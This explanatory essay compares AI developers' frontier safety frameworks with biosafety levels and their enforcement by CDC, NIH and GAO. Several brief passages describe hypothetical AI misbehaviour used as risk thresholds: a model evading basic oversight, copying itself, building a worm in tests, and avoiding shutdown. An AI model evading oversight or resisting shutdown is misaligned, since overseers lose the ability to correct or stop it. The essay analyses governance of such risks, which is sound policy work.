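# Biosafety levels and other industrial analogies in AI developers' safety frameworks

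## Safety frameworks and the industries whose words they use

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when one of its models has them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, written when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 (May 2025 to February 2026), lists twelve developers with such policies.

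Much of the vocabulary in AI developers' safety frameworks comes from older industries. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, the four graded sets of precautions for laboratories that work with biological agents. Google supports some of its release decisions with a "safety case", a term long used in nuclear power and other regulated fields. Developers also test before release and monitor afterwards, much as makers of aircraft and cars do, and they speak of "defense in depth", a nuclear engineering term for a series of protective layers. In the older industries, an outside body can usually inspect, punish or stop the work these terms describe, whereas the AI frameworks began as voluntary promises.

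### How a framework works

A developer starts with the harms it fears most and identifies the paths by which a model could contribute to them. For each path, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The company then tests its models for the ability and for signs that a later version may soon have it.

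Safeguards come in two broad kinds. Security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. Deployment measures limit what users can get out of the model, through trained refusals, monitoring and checks on who has access. Someone at the company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and the model can be released.

The developer controls all of these steps and the text itself. OpenAI (2023) called the first edition of its framework "a living document", and Anthropic (2026) uses the same phrase for its own. In a review published in October 2024, after the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal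 risk, and in the next version it lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting a three-day delay that few outsiders could have discovered. Still, the same company wrote the rule, found the breach, judged how serious it was and changed the rule. Laws in California and the European Union now call for such frameworks, but developers still write them.

### The three frameworks in 2026

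Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version in less than three years, took effect on July 8, 2026. Since a complete rewrite in February 2026, the policy has been based on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which give its estimates of the risk from its deployed models. The policy still has capability thresholds, including one for automating AI research and one for novel chemical or biological weapons, while the notes on the numbered ASLs are in an appendix. Anthropic sets the Roadmap goals and decides when it has met them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that in October 2026 it marked one goal as completed and removed it from the list. That goal was an automated method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects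 part of Anthropic's board, provides some check from outside management. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Also in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2 of April 15, 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger meets five criteria, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open new ones. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness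 Framework* (2025), a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development.

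That same month OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*. No new edition appears among the safety posts OpenAI published between October 7 and November 9. On November 18 the company published measures for three stages of a model's life: research, internal use and external release. The measures include training without an internet connection and a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

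OpenAI has a second scale in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which covers the company's legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework sorts models into three tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and for loss of control. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet. The highest cyber tier, for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, corresponds closely to the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach and says the newer document applies parts of it to specific regulations.

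Google published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026. It was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). In October, Google organised its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) around the framework's thresholds. The main ones are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". An alert threshold sits slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. For each critical level, Google recommends how strongly to protect the model's weights, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation.

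| Level in Google's framework | What a model at this level does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, tracked | Helps actors with low to medium resources toward attacks with significant harm | None stated |
| CBRN uplift 1, critical | Helps the same actors, with added expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1, critical | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks, with added expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
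| Harmful manipulation 1, critical (exploratory) | Systematically changes beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understands its setting and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None stated |
| AI research acceleration 1, critical | Has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | 3 |
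| AI research automation 1, critical | Can replace any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost | 4 |

Google may release a model at a critical level to outside users once its "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. It may also settle for less than the recommended security level if, for instance, its protection matches what other developers give to comparable models. When it weighs the risk of misuse, it may consider that a competitor's equally capable model is already on the market with weaker safeguards. Google reasons that one more such model adds little danger. This is a coherent way to estimate marginal risk, but it makes Google's standard depend on the conduct of the least careful company in the field.

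### Four borrowed terms

Graded levels are the most visible feature that AI developers have borrowed from other industries. Laboratories that use biosafety levels share a common scale, but AI developers do not, although their numbering suggests one. OpenAI has two levels in one document and three tiers in another, while Google numbers each of its critical levels 1 and does not define a level 2 in any domain. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the numbers whether a model at Google's "level 1" is more dangerous than one at OpenAI's "Tier 2".

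The second borrowed idea is testing a product before it reaches the market. Google carries out a full capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and for the period after release it uses the term "post-market monitoring", which comes from product regulation. OpenAI also runs evaluations before deployment and monitors for misuse afterwards. These practices are easy to compare with certification, since aircraft and cars also have to meet safety requirements before customers get them.

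A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Google defines a safety case as "an assessable argument" that it has reduced the severe risks at a critical level to an acceptable degree, and its own governance bodies assess that argument. Other developers also use this form of argument, though not always under that name. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend) through eight numbered claims, with evidence for each and a list of limitations.

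Defense in depth means using several protective layers so that one failure does not lead to an accident. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers for its more dangerous models: control over who gets access, filters that act during a conversation, slower and more thorough monitoring, and rapid response to newly found ways around the safeguards. Google also applies the phrase to its security program.

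A borrowed term can help a developer in two ways. It makes a new document understandable. Few legislators know what a capability evaluation is, but many have some idea of a high-security laboratory or a crash test, and a numbered level fits in a headline. The term can also give the document some of the standing of a regulated industry, whether or not the developer intends it, because readers associate the term with inspectors, licences and decades of accident investigation.

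Research on metaphors in technology policy suggests that such word choices matter. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by the AI law scholar Matthijs Maas, surveyed 55 analogies for AI and distinguished five stages at which metaphors can shape what happens to a technology: innovation, academic study, the regulatory agenda, the policy debate, and legislation and court rulings. Maas warned against the unreflective use of analogies in law. His survey covers analogies for AI itself, while the developers' borrowing is narrower. A company that adopts safety levels compares its precautions with those of a laboratory and need not believe that a language model resembles a virus. But the choice of precautions still involves assumptions about the hazard, which are easy to overlook.

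Google's use of the RAND scale is a small example of borrowing terms well. In a footnote, Google explains that it adopts the goals behind RAND's security levels but not the concrete measures, and it repeats RAND's caution that those measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Readers who see only "Security Level 4" and miss the footnote may well assume that somebody has certified it.

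### Four questions for every comparison

A dangerous microbe or a failing reactor does harm through physical processes, while an AI model does much of its harm through people who misuse it. A thief can also copy a model's weights, and Google notes that whoever has them may be able to remove any safeguards built into the model. Google's tracked level for stealth concerns the danger that a model may work around its own supervision. That danger has no clear counterpart in an aircraft.

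To use a graded scale, someone must be able to tell which grade applies. Google concedes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing and that its findings will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automated AI research, but added that it was finding such thresholds increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not show that they were still below it. This cautious rule is sensible, but a company that needs it knows much less about the hazard than the word "level" implies.

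Two controls with the same name and the same place in a diagram can still fail for quite different reasons. A chatbot's misuse filter faces opponents who study it and try again with different wording, while the filter on a laboratory's exhaust air does not. For this reason, Anthropic planned from the start to retrain its misuse filters regularly on new attacks.

The standing that a borrowed term confers depends mostly on who enforces the controls, whereas its value as an explanation depends more on the hazard and the controls themselves. A comparison can therefore describe accurately what a developer does but mislead readers about what happens if the developer stops. The current frameworks contain little detail about enforcement. In a generally favorable review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI objects that Google does not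 state who can block a deployment or what happens when its internal teams disagree. Google's commitment to inform governments is similarly loose. If a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities where it believes this would help.

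## How biosafety levels work and who enforces them

Biosafety levels grew out of two American efforts of the 1970s, one to protect people who worked with infectious diseases and the other to contain the products of genetic engineering. From 1969 the Center for Disease Control (CDC, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) circulated a booklet, *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*, which sorted microbes into classes by how dangerous they were. The 1974 edition tied those classes to increasing levels of containment, the measures that keep microbes away from people and the environment.

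Genetic engineering raised a different problem, because nobody knew whether the new organisms were dangerous. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended matching containment to the presumed risk of each type of experiment (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine, the guidelines' four levels of physical containment ran from P1, a laboratory with standard equipment, to P4, a specially designed laboratory for potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens. NIH also called for biological containment, the use of host organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory. Committees at each university oversaw the work. The guidelines were binding only for research that NIH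 supported, and a version of that limit still applies today.

Laboratories that handled ordinary infectious agents had no comparable rulebook. In a 1979 review of laboratory infections, the microbiologist Robert Pike concluded that the knowledge and equipment to prevent most of them already existed. But no single American code of practice brought that knowledge together until CDC and NIH published *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL) in March 1984. A table from the first edition, which the National Academies reprinted, lists agents by name, including the bacteria that cause anthrax, brucellosis and leprosy. By 2007, the fifth edition described the manual as "the code of practice for biosafety". The current edition, the sixth, was published in June 2020. In *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, Potts, one of its editors,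 calls the BMBL a set of performance-based guidelines, which means that a laboratory has some freedom in how it reaches the recommended degree of protection.

### What each level requires

Each biosafety level (BSL) sets the minimum practices, safety equipment and building features for a particular piece of work and builds on the level below it. The table combines two summaries of the BMBL. One is from *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The other is from the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024).

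| Level | Work it suits | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Work on an open bench; lab coat, gloves and eye protection; trained and supervised staff |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate hazard that can cause human disease | Restricted access during work; a safety cabinet for anything that may splash or create aerosols; staff with training in pathogens |
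| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled | All work in a safety cabinet; respirators where needed; special engineering and design features |
| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, for which no vaccine or treatment exists, and related agents whose risk is unknown | Full-body suits where needed; an airtight laboratory; filtered exhaust air; strict control of access |

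Aerosols are droplets or particles fine enough to hang in the air, and much of the biosafety scale is meant to keep people from breathing them in. A biological safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it. At BSL-2, staff need the cabinet only for the procedures most likely to release aerosols. At BSL-3, they do every procedure in it, and the building adds protection by drawing air inward from cleaner areas. A laboratory can therefore often move from BSL-1 to BSL-2 with new equipment and training, while moving from BSL-2 to BSL-3 usually requires construction.

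Few laboratories operate at the highest biosafety levels. In 2022, the federal register for the most dangerous agents listed 187 American organisations with BSL-3 laboratories and eight with BSL-4. The true totals may be higher, because laboratories that hold none of those agents don't have to register. By GAO's count, 19 countries and Taiwan have BSL-4 laboratories.

A laboratory's biosafety level covers only part of what keeps people safe. GAO condensed American biosafety and biosecurity guidance into ten components, which include staff training, occupational health, sample inventories, emergency planning and transport rules alongside containment measures.

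### One bacterium at two levels

Biologists also sort the agents themselves into four risk groups, which are easily confused with biosafety levels because both are numbered 1 to 4. Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Group 3 agents can cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable, and they pose a high risk to the infected person but a low risk to the community. Risk Group 4 agents pose a high risk to both, and treatment is usually unavailable.

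A biosafety level sets the precautions for a task, while risk groups classify the microbes themselves. In an older scheme, a copy of which is held by Alfaisal University, the World Health Organization (WHO) related risk groups to laboratory levels but warned that the two did not "equate". Risk groups assume a healthy adult, so they can understate the danger to a worker with a weak immune system. Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard* points out that NIH's list also leaves out mutated and recombined strains, so a researcher who changes a microbe's genes has to reassess its hazard.

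*Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the main cause of tuberculosis, is in Risk Group 3. It spreads through the air, and fewer than ten bacteria may be enough to infect a person. To test a patient for the disease, a hospital technician may spread sputum on a glass slide, kill and stain any bacteria, and look for them under a microscope. George Washington University's *Tuberculosis (TB)*, a safety sheet for its laboratories, recommends BSL-2 for handling clinical specimens without producing aerosols. A CDC table in OhASIS, an online collection of safety manuals, likewise puts smears of killed bacteria among the tasks with the lightest requirements.

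If the laboratory then grows the bacteria to identify the strain or test drugs on it, the microbe is the same but the hazard is much greater. A culture holds far more live bacteria than a smear, and staff have to open, mix and transfer it over weeks. George Washington University recommends BSL-3 for this work. It also advises staff to fix slides on a warming tray instead of over a flame, and allows BSL-2 for small quantities of the weakened strain used as a vaccine.

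The institution doing the work chooses the level in consultation with the principal investigator, the scientist in charge. They consider the agent's properties, the steps that could expose someone, the chance that exposure would cause infection, and how severe the infection would be. For the hospital's smear, the laboratory's management decides. A university that wants to grow an ordinary strain for research also decides for itself, often with advice from a biosafety officer. If it wants to modify the strain genetically and receives NIH money for such research, NIH's rules require a biosafety committee to review the project. Many universities choose to send all work with dangerous microbes to the same committee. *M. tuberculosis* is not on the federal list of the most dangerous agents, so even the cultures do not require federal registration.

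Laboratories sometimes misjudge their own biosafety level. In a survey that the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene (2018) presented at a conference, eight of 16 laboratories called themselves BSL-3, but only two met all the BMBL's criteria for that level. When the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) surveyed American tuberculosis laboratories, 283 of those that performed both smears and cultures reported BSL-2 practices and 11 reported BSL-1, although growing tuberculosis cultures calls for BSL-3. APHL acknowledged that some respondents may have misread the question, but a laboratory that misunderstands the levels is also more likely to apply them incorrectly.

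### Where the force comes from

CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is an advisory document. Its foreword says it "is not intended to be a regulatory document", though it acknowledges that some people use it as one. CDC and NIH do not enforce the BMBL, and a laboratory breaks no federal law merely by ignoring it. The foreword gives "protocol-driven risk assessment" as the core principle because no single document can foresee every combination of risk and precaution.

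Funding conditions are the first way to compel institutions to follow biosafety rules. Some federal agencies require grant recipients to follow the BMBL, and NIH requires recipients of its awards to follow its own guidelines on genetic research. An institution that takes any NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids must follow the NIH guidelines in all such research, whoever funds it. If an institution breaks the terms of its funding, the agency can withdraw the money or refuse future funding.

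Institutional biosafety committees handle daily oversight. A committee has at least five members, two of whom have no other tie to the institution, and the institution registers it with NIH. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2022), certain experiments need approval from both NIH and the committee before they begin, and the principal investigator is responsible for the laboratory's compliance. A committee must also ask NIH before it lowers the containment level of any project (NIH, 2026). Institutions must report serious accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, but must report a clear exposure at BSL-2, or even a possible one at BSL-3 or BSL-4, immediately (NIH, 2026). The committees can stop experiments, but most of their members work for the institution they oversee.

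The Select Agent Regulations work as ordinary law. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress ordered the health and agriculture departments to list and control the agents that could severely threaten the public, animals or plants. The list had 68 entries in August 2024, including the Ebola and smallpox viruses. The controls follow a laboratory from before it obtains an agent until it gives the agent up:

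1. The organisation registers with the government, and nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate. In 2022 the program had 234 registered organisations and 8,516 registered individuals.
2. Every person who will have access undergoes a federal security check.
3. The organisation submits plans for biosafety, security and emergencies. The regulations recommend the BMBL as guidance for the biosafety plan, so advice from that manual can become part of a plan that federal officials review.
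4. The organisation inspects each registered space every year and corrects what it finds. Federal inspectors may also enter without notice.
5. It reports any theft, loss, release or occupational exposure at once, and it obtains approval before it transfers an agent to another registered laboratory.
6. The health department's inspector general can investigate violations and impose fines on organisations and individuals.

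These rules are the strictest in American biosafety, but whether they apply depends on which agents a laboratory keeps. They apply to a BSL-2 laboratory with a listed agent and may not apply to a BSL-3 laboratory without one. The Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties for laboratory biosafety outside this program, and noted that federal policy and guidance generally do not cover privately funded research. A company that pays for its own experiments and holds no listed agent can therefore work with dangerous microbes under little more than general workplace law, any state or local rules, and its own judgment.

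### Accidents inside high containment

The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in three places within a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic. In Singapore, a graduate student caught it in August 2003 in a BSL-3 laboratory where he was studying West Nile virus, because his samples were contaminated with SARS. In Taiwan, a researcher in a BSL-4 laboratory became infected in December after cleaning up a spill. Neither passed the disease on. In Beijing, two researchers at the national virology institute fell ill in the spring of 2004, and the virus spread to relatives and a nurse. That outbreak reached nine cases, and one researcher's mother died.

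Chinese investigators traced the Beijing infections to a batch of virus that staff had moved to a laboratory with weaker protection after a treatment that failed to kill all of it. CDC made a similar mistake in Atlanta in June 2014. Staff in a BSL-3 laboratory chemically treated anthrax bacteria and passed the material to BSL-2 laboratories, where people handled it without the precautions needed for live anthrax. CDC first estimated that about 75 employees might have had contact with live bacteria. None became ill. On July 11, 2014, CDC halted shipments of high-hazard biological materials pending a review, as Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported.

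In both cities, the laboratory where the work began had a suitable biosafety level, but someone wrongly declared a sample dead and sent it to people who had prepared for a lesser hazard. A biosafety level governs the work in a room, and it protects people elsewhere only if staff correctly judge what may leave. GAO later found that regulators did not know how often laboratories sent out dangerous specimens they had not fully killed, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *GAO finds more gaps in oversight of bioterror germs*.

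GAO's 2009 report *High-Containment Laboratories* examined four well-known incidents and concluded that accidents in such laboratories were rare and came mainly from human error or failures of management and equipment. It also warned that insiders could pose a risk and that inventories of biological agents were difficult to control with available technology. Because bacteria can multiply, a count of vials reveals little about how much of an agent a laboratory has. The small number of known accidents deserves some caution, since nobody had a complete count of the laboratories where they could occur.

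### What GAO found

In October 2007, GAO told a congressional hearing that the federal government did not know how many laboratories worked at BSL-3 and BSL-4, or where they were. McCook, in *Congress admits biosafety gaps*, noted that CDC oversaw laboratories that worked with select agents, but not those that worked only with other pathogens, such as the SARS virus. That virus had escaped in three places by then, but American regulators did not add it to the select agent list until 2012. GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) attributed the rising number of laboratories to concern about new infectious diseases and bioterrorism.

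GAO was still reporting in 2014 that no single US agency was responsible for biosafety in all of these laboratories. In Britain, by contrast, a new high-containment laboratory needs approval or a licence from a central body, according to The Scientist's account of the 2009 report. GAO found in 2013 that the United States also lacked national standards for designing, building and operating such laboratories. An American organisation could therefore build a laboratory to its own interpretation of BSL-3 and, unless it handled select agents or took federal money, might never have to undergo a federal inspection.

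The government's own laboratories had weaknesses too. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) compared policies at eight departments and 15 agencies with six basic elements, including incident reporting, training, inventory control and inspections. Policies at five of the departments and nine of the agencies lacked at least one element. Denigan-Macauley (2017), in *High-Containment Laboratories*, told a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf that the select agent program, the strictest part of the American system, had allowed some agencies to oversee their own laboratories. GAO saw a potential conflict of interest and recommended 11 actions to improve oversight.

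In February 2026, GAO compared biosafety guidance in the United States with that of ten other members of the G20 group of major economies. Nine of the ten had guidance comparable to one or more of the ten components GAO identified in American guidance. Australia, Canada and China also matched most of the extra American precautions for high-risk agents. GAO did not examine how well any of these governments enforced their rules, so the comparison cannot show which country's laboratories are safer.

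### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The White House published a policy in May 2024 for experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous or whose results others could misuse. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month the president signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace it. The health department never put the policy into practice and relied instead on older policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

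The replacement, dated July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for what it calls "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers experiments with a substantial risk of changing an agent in ways that could seriously damage society, such as making it more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the policy moves away from relying on a list of named pathogens and could apply to any biological agent. Institutions with federal life-sciences funding must check all their life-sciences research against the new criteria and monitor some research the government does not fund. Work that might meet the definition can still receive federal money, but only after several reviews, including one by an independent body. An institution that breaks the rules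 can lose its funding and its eligibility for up to five years, and a false certification may expose it to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. These penalties are serious for a university but matter much less to a company that has never applied for a federal grant.

On August 19, 2026, NIH proposed replacing its 50-year-old guidelines, and it accepted comments until October 19. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the agency's oversight from genetic engineering to biomedical research with biohazards generally, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease. An NIH-funded university growing an ordinary strain of tuberculosis bacteria for research would then have to follow NIH's biosafety rules. The rules would not cover a hospital's diagnostic smear, because the draft applies only to research.

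The draft would tighten some controls and relax others. NIH would have to approve each institution's written promise to comply, and the approval would last four years. Institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, whereas today an outsider has to request NIH's copies under the Freedom of Information Act. A committee could let one or a few members approve certain lower-risk projects. It could also lower the containment level for a Risk Group 2 agent without asking NIH, though the first such request for a Risk Group 3 or 4 agent would still go to NIH. This division seems reasonable, since it reserves federal attention for the agents that can do the most harm. Publishing the reports would also help outsiders notice an institution that reports suspiciously few incidents.

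The new policy would still be a condition of funding. It would cover privately funded experiments at any institution that receives NIH money, but it would not cover institutions that receive none. NIH asked the public how to encourage those institutions to comply voluntarily, which is about as much as a funding agency can do without a new law.

### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

The fourth edition of the WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in December 2020, no longer bases its advice on four fixed levels. Earlier editions paired risk groups with laboratory levels and warned that the two did not equate, but many people came to treat them as the same. On that reading, a Risk Group 3 agent belongs in a BSL-3 laboratory whatever the work involves. A poor country that required BSL-3 for all work with tuberculosis bacteria would need expensive buildings even for simple diagnostic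 tests such as smears, and it might struggle to keep their ventilation running. It is also a mistake to assume that a well-equipped building makes careless work safe, as the infection in Taiwan's BSL-4 laboratory showed.

Under the fourth edition, staff first assess the task by estimating how likely an exposure or release is and how serious the consequences would be, given the agent, the procedure, the equipment and the competence of the people involved. Most work then needs only a set of core requirements, chiefly good laboratory technique and training. If the risk is higher, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" chosen for that particular risk. The most dangerous work requires "maximum containment measures". The WHO emphasized technique so heavily because many laboratory accidents result from human error and poor practice, which a more elaborate building doesn't correct.

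This approach is harder for the people who make the assessment. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether a laboratory has an airtight room and a working exhaust filter. To check a risk assessment, the inspector needs to understand the experiment and may have to challenge the scientist who knows it best. A laboratory with little experience may also underestimate a risk that a fixed level would have covered. The BMBL has long combined the two methods. Its principle is risk assessment, and the usual result is one of four levels.

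Regulators have practical reasons to keep the numbered levels. In its 2026 draft, NIH asked whether risk groups were still a useful starting point, especially for genetically modified agents, or whether it should rely on the BMBL's levels. The draft also uses those levels to determine which accidents institutions must report to NIH. An institution would have to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, but at BSL-2 it could handle many minor ones internally and disclose them only on its website.

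## 2023: Anthropic builds AI Safety Levels on the biosafety model

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023, and introduced the AI Safety Levels. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as devastation directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic credited the general idea to METR, then called ARC Evals, and to Paul Christiano, the researcher behind much of the design.

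A week later METR published its own account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It says a developer should state which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with its current protections, what those protections are, and how it will test for early warning signs. The developer should also be ready to pause if a model passes the limits, and let outsiders check that it keeps its commitments. METR's account has no numbered levels and doesn't mention biosafety, so Anthropic appears to have added the comparison with laboratories itself.

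### What each level required

Version 1.0 paired each level of ability with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures addressed the dangers of merely having a model, since someone might steal its weights or the model might escape during internal use. Deployment measures addressed the dangers of letting people, including the company's own staff, use it.

| Level | What the model can do | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
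|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic; for example, a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, trained refusals, misuse filters, channels for reporting problems |
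| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or has low-level autonomous abilities | Theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; tests for signs of ASL-4 | Expert attempts at misuse must fail; automated detection of misuse; monitoring of internal use |
| ASL-4 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

The safeguards were cumulative, as in biosafety, so an ASL-3 model also had to meet every requirement of ASL-2. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2 and thought its competitors' best models probably belonged there too.

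A model reached ASL-3 if it made a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already do, or if it passed at least half of a set of tasks designed to detect an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A model also qualified if it could meet either criterion after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Trained refusals therefore did not lower a model's level, because a thief could remove them for less than that.

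Anthropic listed five sample tasks for the autonomy test, each taking a human specialist roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, on a network of almost undefended computers, and another was to add a feature to Flask, a common tool for building websites. One success in ten attempts counted as a pass, because Anthropic assumed someone could easily improve on a 10% success rate. The company described the tasks as placeholders and expected to change them substantially.

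Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have leading experts try to get it to help cause a catastrophe with all its safeguards switched on. It expected this to take at least many dozens of hours on each topic, and it would release the model only if the experts failed. In its launch post, Anthropic contrasted this commitment with a promise only to carry out such tests. A company that promises only to test can still release the model whatever the results.

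Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. It initially guessed that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or might copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. It thought external audits should verify the safeguards at that level.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. To keep that promise, it had to notice in time that a model was approaching a threshold, which is difficult because a model's abilities grow during training and thorough tests are slow.

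The company therefore built in a safety margin, measured in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation a training run would have needed without any improvements in technique. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed to design tests that triggered at about one-sixth of the level of real concern. In the worst case, a model would pass the trigger point just after one test, and the next test would find it at nearly four times the effective compute of the trigger point. Effective compute could then still grow by about half before the model became dangerous.

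This arithmetic works only if abilities increase fairly smoothly with compute. In *Manifest Speech 2024*, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (2024) warned that new abilities sometimes emerge suddenly. The margin also depended on tests that Anthropic called an early attempt in a young field.

If a test triggered before the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. Otherwise, it had to define the next level and put its containment measures in place before resuming. If the model had already passed the real threshold, staff would lock down the weights, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

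Anthropic's board could change these commitments by amending the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could also loosen the restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments.

Version 1.0 was stricter than METR's advice on competition. METR suggested that a developer might keep scaling if its competitors posed an unacceptable danger and it had exhausted every other remedy, as long as it openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it was not acceptable for its models to be dangerous just because other companies' models were. It relaxed this position in the second version.

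### The two scales side by side

| | Biosafety levels | AI Safety Levels in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the level depends on | The agent and the work someone plans to do with it | The model's most dangerous abilities |
| When someone assigns it | Before the work begins | During training, then again every three months |
| Who assigns it | The institution, with the scientist in charge and sometimes a biosafety committee | Anthropic |
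| Highest level | BSL-4, with detailed requirements | ASL-4, undefined, with further levels likely above it |
| Who may change the rules | CDC and NIH | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust |

Laboratories choose their own biosafety levels, just as Anthropic assesses itself, but they choose from a scale that somebody else wrote. A university that finds BSL-3 too expensive can misjudge its work or ignore the manual, but it cannot change what the level means. Anthropic could redefine ASL-3, provided its board approved and it published the change before acting on it.

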